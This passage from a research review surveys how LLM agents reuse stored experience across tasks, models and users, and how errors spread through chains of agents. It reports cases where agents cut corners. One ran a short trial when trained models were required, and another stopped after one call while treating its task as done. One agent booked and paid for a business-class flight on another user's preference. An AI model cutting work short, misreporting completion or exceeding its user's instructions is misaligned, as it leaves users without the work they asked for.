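| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real code) | 73.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 77.0 |
| TerminalBench2 (command-line tasks) | 31.5 | 27.0 | 34.8 | 37.1 | 36.0 |
| ReplicationBench (astrophysics papers) | 11.1 | 12.2 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 18.9 |
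| MLGym-Bench (machine-learning research) | 66.7 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| All tasks | 52.3 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 56.0 |

The averages rise steadily from the most detailed form of experience to the most general. Trajectories lowered results on TerminalBench2 and MLGym-Bench, although the drop on MLGym-Bench is only one task out of 12. But they gave the best results of any form on LiveCodeBench and Aider Polyglot. Kim and colleagues write that raw logs often cause negative transfer, but trajectories helped slightly on average.

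The agent solved 257 of 491 tasks without memory, 262 with trajectories and 275 with insights. The 13-task gap between trajectories and insights would be significant at the 5% level only if the two forms gave different results on about 40 tasks or fewer. The gains are also smaller for single attempts, with an average success rate of 43.5% without memory, 43.8% with trajectories and 45.4% with insights. More than half of the gain from insights on single attempts came from ReplicationBench. Insights also helped two other models over three attempts, by 2.6 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and 1.8 for Qwen3-Coder.

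Trajectories may have done worse for reasons other than their level of detail. They are much longer than insights. The program also chose them by comparing the new task with old tasks, whereas for the other forms, the agent first wrote a short plan and the program looked for memories similar to it. Searching by plan may find more useful memories.

Kim and colleagues therefore also compared specific and general memories within one form. They asked a model to guess the original task from each insight, and treated a closer guess as a sign that the insight was more specific. On three benchmarks, the most general 30% of insights raised the average score by 1.9 points over no memory, and the most specific 30% raised it by 0.8. This fits the claim that generality helps, but a difference of 1.1 points is too small to settle it. Using the full set of insights raised the score by 2.8 points, more than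 either group.

### Habits carry over better than algorithms

To find out how the insights helped, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 examine the tasks the agent failed without memory but solved with insights, and sort the reasons for success into ten categories. Specific algorithms and data structures accounted for only 5.5% of the gains. Most of the rest came from working habits, such as making small edits and checking each one, writing tests when the task supplies none, and keeping to the required output format.

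In one case, the agent had to fix Django, a framework for building websites. Without memory, it made a simple change that raised an error in certain situations, and the fix failed the tests. With memory, it had an insight from a programming contest about writing a few quick tests to check small fixes. The insight didn't mention Django, but the agent changed a different file this time and succeeded.

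The 5.5% figure probably understates how well algorithms could transfer. The instructions for writing insights were to write lessons without specific details, which would have removed many algorithms before the test began. Some tasks will also have been solved by luck in the second set of attempts, and GPT-5 would still have assigned a reason to those successes.

### How a memory does harm

Kim and colleagues also examined tasks that the agent solved without memory and failed with it. They found three main causes.

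Sometimes the old task resembles the new one only on the surface, and the agent carries over assumptions that don't hold. One agent had to complete C++ files that convert ages into years on other planets. It retrieved a workflow for creating a single file in the language R by writing the whole file at once. It overwrote the C++ files in the same way, without checking their structure, and failed.

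A memory about testing can also make an agent too confident. The agent writes a superficial check, passes it, and never compares its work with the requirements. In a related case, the insight was to check that data files were present before starting an expensive experiment. The agent used this to justify a short trial run when the task called for properly trained models.

The third cause is following a sound, familiar procedure too rigidly on a task it doesn't suit. The agent may then add unnecessary steps or break a rule of the new task.

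Copying a log can lead an agent into error. One trajectory in the study, from a house-price task, included a command with the `sparse` option and the error it caused. An agent on another task used this log to guide its first steps and ended with an error, which Kim and colleagues attribute to blind copying. Another agent had an insight from the same benchmark, to inspect the grading code and adapt to library changes, and solved its task.

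*When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) concludes from earlier work that neither a memory's similarity to the task nor its past success guarantees that it will help. Kim and colleagues found that picking the three most similar memories raised the average on three benchmarks from 58.4% to 63.0%. Two more elaborate methods did worse. The average was 59.8% when a model chose the best three memories from 20 candidates, and 60.8% when it rewrote the memories to suit the task. They suggest that an agent can't predict at the start of a long task what it will need to know later. The differences amount to a handful of tasks, so the safest conclusion is that extra processing doesn't reliably help.

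Average performance rose as Kim and colleagues increased the pool from a quarter of its memories to all of them, probably because the agent was more likely to find something relevant. Drawing memories from more benchmarks generally helped too. One model wrote all the memories, so more experience can help even when it doesn't come from a greater variety of agents. This makes it more likely that the gains from larger groups in XferAgent came partly from the extra attempts.

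### A similar description and an opposite goal

*STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most dramatic case of negative transfer. It compared several memory systems on four benchmarks, including ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. An agent without memory succeeded on a family of ScienceWorld tasks about finding living things. An agent using Hermes, an open-source framework with its own lasting memory, scored −100 on them with one model and −80 with another. Hermes had retrieved a concrete procedure for a task that looked similar but had the opposite goal, and the agent followed it step by step.

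Searches by similarity are prone to this mistake because opposite tasks often share most of their words. STRATA, the system that Zhu and colleagues propose, tries to prevent it by labelling each memory with its operation and its object. It scores a memory as

$$s = 0.40c + 0.25g + 0.30t + 0.05w,$$

where $c$ and $g$ measure how similar the content and the goal are in meaning, $t$ is the share of labels in common, and $w$ is the overlap in words.

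Suppose the task is to cool tin until it solidifies, and the memory explains how to heat tin until it melts. The task is labeled "cool" and "tin", and the memory is labeled "heat" and "tin", so they share one of three distinct labels and $t = 1/3$. If $c = g = 0.9$ and $w = 0.5$, the score is 0.71, far above the minimum of 0.35 that STRATA requires. A correct memory about cooling lead would also share one of three labels with the task, so the labels alone can't distinguish the two memories.

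STRATA therefore adds links between memories with opposite operations. When it retrieves one memory, it also retrieves the linked one, with a warning not to confuse them. Without these links, STRATA scored 78.7 on ScienceWorld, slightly below the 80.6 of an agent without memory. Links placed by hand raised the score to 89.8, and links that a rule created automatically raised it to 96.7. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, the automatic links raised the score from 89.5 to 98.6. On web tasks, which seldom involve opposite operations, they raised it by only 1.8 points.

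The evidence for the repair has some gaps. The ScienceWorld test has only 23 tasks, and Zhu and colleagues added the links to STRATA, not to Hermes. The rule also relies on a list of opposites they supplied, which contains only two pairs, heating/cooling and creating/deleting. Neither pair obviously covers the task of finding living things, so the links might not have prevented the failure that motivated them.

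STRATA's results also suggest that collecting more memories doesn't always help. When Zhu and colleagues stopped it from deleting anything, it kept 269 workflows, put 48.7 lines of memory in each prompt, and averaged 70.7 across the benchmarks. With deletion, it kept 201 workflows, used 23.3 lines, and averaged 72.9. Kim's agent read three memories regardless of the pool's size, so a larger pool gave it more to choose from without lengthening the prompt.

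### The same task or a new one

FORGE (Bogdanov et al.) seems to contradict the claim that general lessons work best. In its tests, worked examples produced better returns than rules for three of the four models, although rules used about 40% fewer tokens.

The difference may come from how closely the test task resembled the one that produced the experience. FORGE's agents faced the same network-defence task in practice and in the test, so specific details were likely to remain correct. Kim's agents received memories only from benchmarks other than the one they were working on.

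Kim and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for generality, and it depends on this point. They divide a memory into a general part $g$ and a specific part $s$, and model its value for a new task $x$ as

$$U \propto \langle x, g \rangle - \langle x, s \rangle,$$

where the brackets measure how closely each part matches the task. With a fixed total amount of content, they show that a memory's expected value rises with the share of $g$. But the minus sign treats a match with specific details as a cost, and the proof assumes that those details are noise on a new task. When the agent repeats a task, the details are often just what it needs, and the second term should be positive.

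The distance between tasks may not explain the whole difference between FORGE's results and Kim's, because the studies differ in other ways too. FORGE's examples are demonstrations that a model wrote from logs, rather than the raw logs themselves, and the program kept the memories of whichever agent performed best. Still, several other studies suggest that the distance between tasks matters.

*LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested memories in ten environments, including household tasks, web search and data analysis. The agents had past trajectories from the same environments, so they faced new variants of familiar tasks. The table gives average scores in percent.

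| Memory | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 41.1 | 34.0 |
| Raw trajectories (Synapse) | 39.2 | 46.4 | 42.0 |
| Insights (ExpeL) | 41.9 | 43.9 | 43.3 |
| General skills (AutoSkill) | 33.2 | 40.6 | 35.8 |
| Trajectories and skills (LifeMem) | 44.1 | 48.0 | 46.5 |

Raw trajectories raised scores by 5 to 10 points in this study, far more than in Kim's, while general skills did much worse. The best results came from LifeMem, which combines trajectories from the same environment with skills drawn from groups of similar procedures across environments. Qiu and colleagues argue that raw trajectories seldom carry over to another environment because the available actions differ.

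General lessons can also mislead agents on a familiar task. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tested agents in unfamiliar games and found that, with the model Kimi K3, raw histories beat methods that extract rules or workflows. In a game where agents combine ingredients to make gems, an agent running on Opus 5 saw one combination fail and wrote a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. A raw history would have recorded only the one failure, so the agent could have drawn a better conclusion later.

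Even a small change in a task can make a previously accurate detail harmful. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a game in which the direction of a control reverses between levels. All three Opus 5 runs carried the old direction into the next level. One run only corrected the value, and was wrong again when the control reversed at the following level. The other two made a better repair by rewriting their programs so that they had to supply the direction each time, which kept the procedure and removed the one detail that could change.

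Mirtaheri and colleagues found with code repairs that experience from a different environment doesn't always do harm, even as raw logs. In *Use and Disuse* (2026), agents took memories from household tasks to science experiments and from question answering to fact-checking, then continued learning. Only two memory methods helped in both cases. So similarity between tasks is a useful guide to which details will transfer, but developers still need to test a memory on the tasks they care about.

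*MemTransfer* (2026) comes closest to testing distance directly, comparing six forms of memory under original and changed conditions. Some forms worked well from the original starting point but much worse after a change. Replacing relevant demonstrations with histories of other tasks also lowered success. Summaries performed more consistently across starting points, but worse than most other forms when a remembered route was out of date. The tests used only one warehouse and one model to choose actions. A fuller test would compare all four of Kim's forms, written from the same attempts, on a repeated task, a variant and a different task.

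### Skills from whole tasks and from subtasks

Experience can also vary in how much of a task it covers. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) compared skills that describe a whole task with skills that describe one part of it. A skill here is a reusable procedure, written as a text note or as a function in code. In one example, an agent had to order all the weightlifting benches in an online shopping cart. The whole-task function kept the product's name as its default setting. The subtask functions covered logging in, filtering a cart and placing an order, and any shopping task could use them.

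Feng and colleagues tested 11 models on 809 tasks involving phone-style apps, office documents and data analysis. One agent worked on each task as a whole, and another split it into subtasks. Both learned from their own earlier tasks in the same benchmark. The table gives average success in percent.

| Stored skills | Whole-task agent | Subtask agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 24.8 |
| Text | 20.9 | 26.7 |
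| Code | 18.0 | 25.3 |

Whole-task skills made the agent worse on average, while subtask skills made it better. The pattern held when Feng and colleagues reran four of the models with the tasks in a different order. It also held on the app tasks for the strongest model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, whose success rate fell from 68.1% to 58.0% with whole-task text skills and rose from 68.3% to 72.4% with subtask text skills. Its success rate was higher still with subtask code skills, at 77.5%.

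To check that the difference came from the skills and not from how the agents worked, Feng and colleagues gave the subtask skills to the whole-task agent. Across two models, that agent scored an average of 9.9 points higher than with its own skills. The gap would be smaller for most models, because one of the two was GPT-OSS-120B, whose success on the app tasks had fallen from 27.3% to 1.0% with whole-task code skills. In 69% of those tasks, the model stopped within two steps because it called the retrieved function once and treated the task as finished.

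Whole-task skills did harm in Feng's study, while raw trajectories helped a lot in Qiu's tests, even though both studies used experience from the same environments. The quality of the experience may explain the difference. About three quarters or more of the skills in Feng's study came from tasks that the agent had failed. Many of Qiu's trajectories came with the benchmarks as training material, and two thirds of those that the researchers generated were successful. A failed task can still include several subtasks that the agent did correctly, which may be why subtask skills held up despite the same failure rate.

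Feng and colleagues also measured how general a useful skill should be. They call a skill specific if it closely matches at least one task, and abstract if it is relevant to many. To calculate abstractness, they turn the skill's similarity to each of $N$ tasks into a probability distribution $p$ with entropy $H(p)$, and take

$$\frac{e^{H(p)}}{N}.$$

A skill equally relevant to 100 tasks scores 1 for abstractness, and a skill relevant to only one of them scores 0.01. A skill such as "Work carefully" would score high, but it doesn't closely match any task.

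For the subtask agent, success rose and then fell as skills became more abstract, and also as they became more specific. Abstraction multiplied by specificity was a better predictor of success. When Feng and colleagues split each set of skills in half by this product, the higher-scoring half led to more successes in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 5.2 points. These results conflict with Kim's mathematical model, in which greater abstraction is always better. A lesson should leave out what will change between tasks and keep enough detail to tell the agent what to do.

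### What each form is good for

Trajectories are most useful when an agent will repeat a task or work in the same environment with the same tools. They preserve exact command names and settings, which a shorter record may lose. They also provide evidence to go back to when a rule turns out to be wrong. But they take up a lot of context, and an agent may copy the mistakes in them along with the successes.

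*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) reports that workflows help an agent plan, while short examples of individual tool calls help it get the details right. A workflow should usually cover one subtask, and it should leave any value that might change for the agent to fill in. Because an agent can execute a workflow directly, it should first check that the workflow's goal matches the current task.

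A summary explains why an attempt succeeded or failed, which can help an agent decide whether an old case applies to a new task. Insights work best for experience from very different tasks, especially for habits such as testing and checking requirements. They also take up little space in a prompt. Their main weakness is that a model can draw too broad a lesson from one event. The survey recommends keeping the original cases alongside the insights, so that an agent with an unusual task can check what a lesson was based on.

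## Sharing experience across different models and different users

A lesson usually contains more than knowledge of the task. It can also reflect the contributing agent's habits, such as writing many short commands instead of one full script, and its user's preferences, such as how to name functions. These matter little when an agent reuses its own lessons for the same user, but they can mislead an agent that works for someone else or runs on a different backbone model (the language model underneath the agent). In XferAgent, Li and colleagues pooled lessons from agents on different frameworks, but agents with different backbone models can differ in ability as well as in tools.

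### Contrasting attempts by different models

*MemCollab* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an agent uses lessons from another model's attempts. The main receiving agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, and the other model was the larger Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the 7B agent's accuracy in percent. MATH500 consists of mathematics problems, like GSM8K, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks, like MBPP.

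| Source of the lessons | MATH500 | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 85.4 | 47.9 | 42.7 |
| Its own attempts | 60.0 | 86.2 | 50.2 | 42.7 |
| The 32B model's attempts | 50.6 | 86.6 | 48.6 | 34.1 |
| Contrast between its own attempts | 58.4 | 85.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| Contrast between the two models (MemCollab) | 67.0 | 87.4 | 57.6 | 74.4 |

Plain lessons from the 32B model lowered the agent's scores on MATH500 and HumanEval and slightly raised its scores on the other two benchmarks. On MATH500, the agent scored 9.4 points higher with lessons from its own attempts, even though the 32B model is better at these problems.

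MemCollab is meant to keep the knowledge in a lesson and remove the habits. It works as follows:

1. Two or more models attempt the same training problem, which has a known answer or a set of tests.
2. The program marks one attempt as preferred. This is the strongest model's attempt, unless that attempt failed and another model succeeded.
3. The strongest model compares the preferred attempt with each of the others, and writes down what to do and what to avoid.
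4. The program labels each lesson with the type of problem and the two models it came from.
5. For a new problem, the program keeps lessons that match the problem's type and come from comparisons involving the receiving model. It then gives the agent the most relevant ones.

In one case, one model wrongly assumed that the events in a probability problem were independent, while the other worked through the cases in order. The resulting lesson was to list the cases explicitly and avoid assuming independence. On a new problem, an agent made the same mistake without the lesson but found the right answer with it.

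Ideally, each pair has one success and one failure, but the rule in step 2 also allows two successes or two failures. When only two models contribute, the filter by model in step 5 has no effect because every lesson comes from the same two models.

### How much the second model adds

Contrasting two attempts by the 7B model alone raised its HumanEval score from 42.7% to 73.3%, which accounts for most of MemCollab's gain. Using a second model, as MemCollab does, added 1.1 points, or about two of the 164 problems. This difference could easily be chance, because MemCollab's HumanEval score had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across random seeds.

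The second model seems to have helped more on other tests. It added 8.6 points on MATH500, where scores barely varied between seeds, and 5.1 on MBPP. It added an average of 4.1 points for the 7B model and 2.2 for the 32B model over the four tests. Llama-3-8B gained 8.9 points when paired with the 32B model.

Some of this benefit may come from the 32B model being better at writing lessons. When the 7B model wrote the MemCollab lessons instead, it scored 65.9% on HumanEval, lower than with lessons drawn from contrasting its own attempts. Isolating the value of the second model's attempts would require the same model to write the lessons in both conditions.

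A second model can apparently help even if it is weaker. Llama-3-8B alone solves only 27.4% of MATH500, but pairing it with the 7B model raised the 7B model's score to 63.8%, compared with 58.4% from contrasting the 7B model's own attempts. Llama may have made mistakes that the 7B model could learn to avoid. Over all four tests, however, the pairing's advantage was only 1.5 points.

Chang and colleagues explain the method by writing an attempt as $\tau = f(s, b)$, where $s$ is the reasoning the task requires and $b$ is the model's bias. They assume that the lesson depends only on $s$, but comparing two models doesn't guarantee this. If the stronger model always lists its variables first, the lesson's writer may credit its success to that habit. Two attempts by the same model share most of their habits, so their differences are arguably a better guide to what caused the success. But this comparison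 requires the model to succeed at least once, and a second model can supply a success when it doesn't.

Chang and colleagues also swapped the preferred and rejected attempts before writing the lessons. With these lessons, the 7B model scored 52.9% on MBPP, compared with 47.9% without memory and 57.6% with the attempts in the right order. This suggests that some of the benefit depends little on telling good attempts from bad ones. The lessons may have helped partly by showing the agent how to use its code tool. On HumanEval, MemCollab reduced the agent's average number of turns from 3.3 to 1.5.

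MemCollab also helped a more recent model, raising GPT-5-mini's success rate on the simulated apps of AppWorld from 47.7% to 63.3%. The test didn't compare this result with using lessons from GPT-5-mini's own attempts, so it can't show what the second model contributed.

### When another model's lessons help

Kim and colleagues got more favourable results from simply passing on another model's insights, again from benchmarks other than the one under test. The table gives the average success rate on single attempts, in percent, over three coding benchmarks.

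| Receiving model | Source of the insights | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 51.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-Coder | 52.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | Itself | 54.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | None | 48.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5-mini | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Itself | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | None | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | GPT-5-mini | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Itself | 41.3 |

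Another model's insights raised the average in all four pairings, but by only 0.3 to 1.5 points, and never by more than the model's own insights did. Results on individual benchmarks were less consistent. Qwen3-Coder's insights lowered GPT-5-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified from 62.3% to 60.7%. On LiveCodeBench's contest problems, Qwen3-Coder scored 78.0% with GPT-5-mini's insights and 74.0% with its own.

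Other studies report much larger gains from borrowed experience. In *CoEvoSkills* (2026), skills developed by Claude Opus 4.6 raised the success rates of six other models by about 35 to 44 percentage points. GPT-5.2 reached 65.0% with them and 69.8% with its own. *SkillRevise* (2026) tested four models on 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 28.1% to 57.9% with GPT-5.5's skills and to 71.9% with skills revised for it. Kimi 2.6 rose from 28.1% to 33.3% with GPT-5.5's skills and to 57.9% with skills revised for it.

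A model can benefit more from another model's experience than from its own. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested a shared memory that their company develops on simulated customer service tasks at a bank. Mistral Large succeeded 6.4% of the time without memory, 17.0% with its own lessons and 28.9% with lessons from Claude Sonnet 5. The comparison gives Sonnet's lessons an advantage, because Mistral had to build its own memory from scratch over four passes through the tasks. But even on the last of those passes, Mistral solved only 23 of 97 tasks (23.7%). Mistral's lessons also helped Sonnet, raising its success rate from 24.8% to 31.4%.

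These lessons came from verified corrections, and the agents faced the same tasks again, so the lessons were largely facts about what the bank required in a given situation, which any model could use.

### Why the results differ

The format of the lessons probably explains part of the difference between MemCollab and Kim's study. Kim's insights mostly describe general working habits, which suit many models. Chang's plain lessons outline the steps of a solution and give a template for the answer, so they can reflect more of one model's way of solving problems. Format can't be the whole reason, though, because lessons in the same format helped the 7B model on MATH500 when they came from its own attempts.

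*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of a model-specific habit. Each model developed written skills over repeated attempts, keeping a change only if it improved that model's score on validation tasks. On spreadsheet tasks, skills from the small Qwen-3.5-4B cut Gemini-3.5-Flash's accuracy from 50.5% to 18.1%. These skills included workarounds such as single-line Python commands, which helped the small model avoid errors but kept Gemini from writing complete scripts. They also added so many separate checks that Gemini could run out of steps before finishing. Skills from the larger Qwen-3.6-27B raised Gemini's accuracy to 63.4%, and Gemini's own skills raised it to 76.6%.

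This was an extreme case. Across all pairings in the study, a borrowed skill did better than the model's own in 23 of 54 comparisons, and worse than no skill in only 7 of 56. Five of those seven involved skills from the 4B model.

A lesson can also require something the receiving model can't do. The 4B model's skills for searching long documents lowered its own accuracy from 30.2% to 28.5%, but raised the 27B model's from 42.1% to 52.9%. The small model had found a good procedure but often failed to follow it. Chang's 7B model may have had the same trouble with the 32B model's lessons. If so, removing the 32B model's habits would not be enough to fix the problem.

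A model's size doesn't reliably predict whether it will benefit from a shared skill. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, gave six models the same spreadsheet skill, written from GPT-5.4's attempts. The gains ranged from 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 9.5 for Qwen3.5-35B. A skill written from the attempts of the weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2 points. In *Program-Aided Patchable Skill Evolution* (2026), skills from the strongest of three models were the most useful to all three. But in Huang's main spreadsheet tests, GPT-5.4 outscored the other models when none had skills, yet wrote the least useful skills from other models' attempts.

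Transfer also depends on the type of task. In the *WikiSkill* tests, mathematics skills carried over well between models, and even those from the 4B model raised Gemini's score from 33.0% to 67.5%. Mathematics itself is therefore unlikely to have caused the problem in Chang's experiment. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) found that moving a memory to another dataset did more damage than moving it to another model.

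Noise may explain some of the rest. Without memory, the 7B model's HumanEval score had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across seeds, so luck could account for much of the 8.6-point drop when it used the 32B model's lessons. The drop on MATH500 was only 8 questions out of 500. Kim's smallest gain, 0.3 points, could also be due to chance. In both studies, a model's own lessons did at least as well on average as plain lessons from another model. The results differ mainly in whether the borrowed lessons were slightly better or slightly worse than no memory.

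Most facts about a task and general working habits probably transfer between models, while many workarounds for one model's weaknesses probably don't. The two are hard to tell apart by reading. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to pick the more useful of two skills, it was right in 46.4% of 151 pairs. Developers should test a shared lesson on each model that will use it. They may also benefit from collecting attempts by several models. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 73.1% accuracy with skills built from several models' attempts, compared with 36.0 to 59.4% for skills from one model.

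### Keeping preferences with their owner

A lesson can also fail because it suits a different person's needs. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* describes a skill for reading PDF files adapted to two professional roles, one that needed executive summaries and one that needed data for analysis. Using either version in the other role lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. The receiving agent may be able to follow such a lesson, but the result isn't what its user wants.

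*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes ShareMem, a system for organisations in which each person has their own agent. It keeps three kinds of memory: each user's preferences, each user's reusable experience, and a pool of experience that everyone shares. Preferences never enter the shared pool directly.

After an eligible session, a language model updates the user's own experience. It is told to replace personal details with blanks and to note which preferences an agent should look up. If it changes anything, a second step determines whether and how to update the shared pool. When an agent starts a task, the program selects a total of up to five lessons from the user's own experience and the shared pool. It also retrieves up to ten of that user's preferences, and the agent can search for more as it works. The program fixes the user's identity, so an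 agent can't search another person's preferences.

An agent can use lessons from another user's agent without seeing or adopting that user's naming rules. Suppose Ana's agent has learned a good way to write small functions, and Ana wants every function name to contain "chx". The shared lesson might be to handle unusual inputs, look up the user's naming rules, write the function and check the names. Ben wants function names to end in "_y". His agent follows the same procedure, finds his rule in his preferences, and names its greatest common divisor function `gcd_y`.

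### What users gain from sharing

Hu and colleagues compared ShareMem with agents that had only their own user's experience and preferences. On Mind2Web, which tests whether an agent chooses the right action at each step on recorded web pages, sharing raised step success by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points across four models. The largest gain was with Qwen 3.6-27B, from 43.06% to 47.16%. Mind2Web includes no user preferences, so it measures only the value of shared procedures.

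The conditions favoured sharing because the researchers made sure that no user had previous experience of the websites in their test, while another user had. When the researchers divided the same experience so that users already knew the website in about half of their tasks, the gain from sharing for Qwen fell from 4.10 points to 1.30. When users knew the website in nearly all of their tasks, sharing made almost no difference (−0.13 points).

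The benefit of sharing also depended on the quality of the experience. In the main Mind2Web test, which used human demonstrations, sharing gave an advantage of 4.7 points. When Hu and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with agents' own attempts, including failed actions, the advantage fell to 0.3 points. An organisation whose agents learn only from one another's unchecked work might therefore gain very little from sharing.

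The gains were smaller on the other two benchmarks. Sharing added 1.25 to 2.46 points on VitaBench 2.0, where agents order food and book travel for users whose preferences change. On MemoryCode, where agents must follow a user's coding rules from earlier sessions, it added 0.16 to 2.91 points on a 100-point scale. Access to the user's own preferences helped far more. For Qwen, it raised the score from 7.0 to 26.9 on VitaBench and from 2.6 to 59.8 on MemoryCode.

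The lessons seem to have helped on MemoryCode partly because they led agents to look up the right preferences. Local and shared lessons together added 9.48 points when Qwen could search for more preferences during a task, but only 1.37 when it had just the initial ten. Of the three sets of users, ShareMem scored highest on one where the shared pool ended up with a single entry.

### When other users' preferences are available

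Hu and colleagues also tested a version in which agents could retrieve other users' preferences, labelled with their source and presented only as hints. The table compares average scores for the user's own memory, this more open version and ShareMem.

| Model | VitaBench: own | VitaBench: open | VitaBench: ShareMem | MemoryCode: own | MemoryCode: open | MemoryCode: ShareMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
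| Qwen 3.6-27B | 26.9 | 25.9 | 29.1 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 22.6 | 24.0 | 25.0 | 78.4 | 77.2 | 78.5 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 18.3 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 56.2 | 50.1 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.9 | 23.0 | 23.1 | 68.1 | 63.0 | 69.0 |

The open version did worse than ShareMem in all eight comparisons, and worse than sharing nothing in five. It also shared experience, but other users' preferences often cancelled out the benefit of that experience.

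Some agents applied the wrong person's preference despite the labels. A DeepSeek agent followed another user's rule and named a function `fn_gcd_chx`, although its own user required function names to end in "_y". Another agent followed a different user's preference and booked and paid for a business-class flight, although the task required economy.

A language model audited the failures and confirmed this kind of misuse in about 3.4% of them on each benchmark, and in 10.7% of Gemma's failures on MemoryCode. The audit may have missed cases, but misuse probably isn't the only problem. The open version reserved seven of the ten places for the user's own preferences, so other people's preferences could displace up to three of the user's that the agent needed.

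### The limits of privacy

ShareMem's strongest privacy protection is that agents can search only their own user's preferences. The shared pool is less protected because it relies on a language model to follow instructions to remove personal details. If the model leaves in an address or a client's name, other users' agents may retrieve it. Hu and colleagues write that real deployments should require consent and safeguards against unintended sharing. Their experiments used public benchmarks and measured task performance, so they don't show how often private information would leak.

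Removing names and values from a lesson may not be enough to hide whose experience it came from. If a lesson is about filing an unusual kind of medical claim, people in a small team may guess who filed one. An organisation could reduce this risk by sharing a lesson only after several people's experience supports it, but it would then lose the rare experience that others are least likely to have.

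Deleting shared experience is also difficult. ShareMem selects what to keep in its shared pool independently of users' own memories, so removing a lesson from a user's memory doesn't necessarily remove it from the pool. The shared version may have been merged with other people's lessons. To withdraw a contribution, a user would need a record of every shared lesson that drew on it.

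## How a mistake spreads through a group of agents

A mistake is even harder to trace through a group of agents than a shared lesson, because when two agents make the same mistake, one may have copied the other or each may have made it independently. The difference matters because cutting the link between two agents stops copying but doesn't prevent a mistake that both would make anyway.

### Telling the kinds of error apart

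Suppose a company's server fails at 14:00. Agent A reads the server's log and writes to B, which can also read the log. B reports to C, and C decides what to fix. The table lists four ways this could go wrong.

| Kind of error | Example | Comparison that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | A misreads the time as 16:00 and B repeats it | Rerun B without A's message: the error goes away |
| Shared | A and B both overlook the log's time zone | Rerun B without A's message: the error remains |
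| Distorted in relay | A writes that the failure was probably at 14:00, and B tells C that it was certainly at 14:00 | Give C the original message in place of B's version |
| Growing | Given the wrong time, C blames the wrong update and removes it | Correct the time just before C starts: the later mistakes go away |

Each comparison needs many runs. If B gets the time wrong in 30% of runs by itself and in 50% after reading A's wrong message, A's message accounts for only 20 of the 50 points. Someone who read only the conversations would blame A for all 50. A stricter test would have A suggest a time that B would never reach alone, such as 03:00. If B then writes 03:00, it has almost certainly copied A.

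Distortion can do harm as agents relay information even if none of them writes anything false, and a program that checks each sentence for truth would miss it. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) gives a brief example in which agents assessed applications and one described a risk as "slightly elevated but acceptable". The agents acting as risk managers took the hedge as a sign of hidden risk and denied 23% more applications than when the same data came in neutral wording.

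When one error leads to others, the number of false statements at the end is a poor measure of how many separate mistakes the agents made. One misread time can lead to ten false statements. Correcting it early would prevent all ten, while ten separate mistakes would need ten corrections. An error can also outlast the conversation if an agent saves it to memory.

### A chain that makes and corrects errors

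A simple model shows how errors build up when agents work one after another. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Each agent receives one claim from the agent before it. If the claim is right, the agent makes it wrong with probability 0.05. If it is wrong, the agent corrects it with probability 0.2. Let $e_i$ be the probability that the claim is wrong after step $i$. Then

$$e_i = 0.8\,e_{i-1} + 0.05\,(1 - e_{i-1}).$$

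Starting from a correct claim, the error rate is 5% after one step, 8.75% after two and about 19% after ten. It levels off when new errors and corrections balance, at

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.2} = 0.2.$$

If agents never corrected anything, the error rate would reach 40% after ten steps and keep rising towards 100%. Either doubling the correction rate or halving the rate of new errors brings the long-run error rate down to about 11%.

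The chance of error also moves towards 20% when it starts higher. If the first draft has a 40% chance of being wrong, the next agent reduces that to 35%, and later agents reduce it further. The same agents would therefore seem to spread errors when the first draft is good and remove them when it is bad. If a study reports only whether errors rose or fell along a chain, its result may mostly reflect how accurate the first agent was.

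In the model, an old error is as easy to correct as a new one, which may be too optimistic. By the tenth step, several agents may have repeated the error in their own words and based other claims on it.

### What happened in real chains

Two studies from June 2026 followed hallucinations, meaning fluent claims that are false or unsupported, through groups of language models. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the prompt and any earlier answers, then wrote its own version. A program split the answers into separate claims and used reference facts and a language model's judgment to score them from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more hallucination.

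In three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last. The researchers also matched claims between consecutive agents. Of the claims they classified, the next agent corrected 35.2%, made 19.4% less wrong, left 21.3% as wrong as before and made 7.3% worse. It deleted 11.4%, and in 3.8% of cases it spoiled or needlessly removed a claim that had been right.

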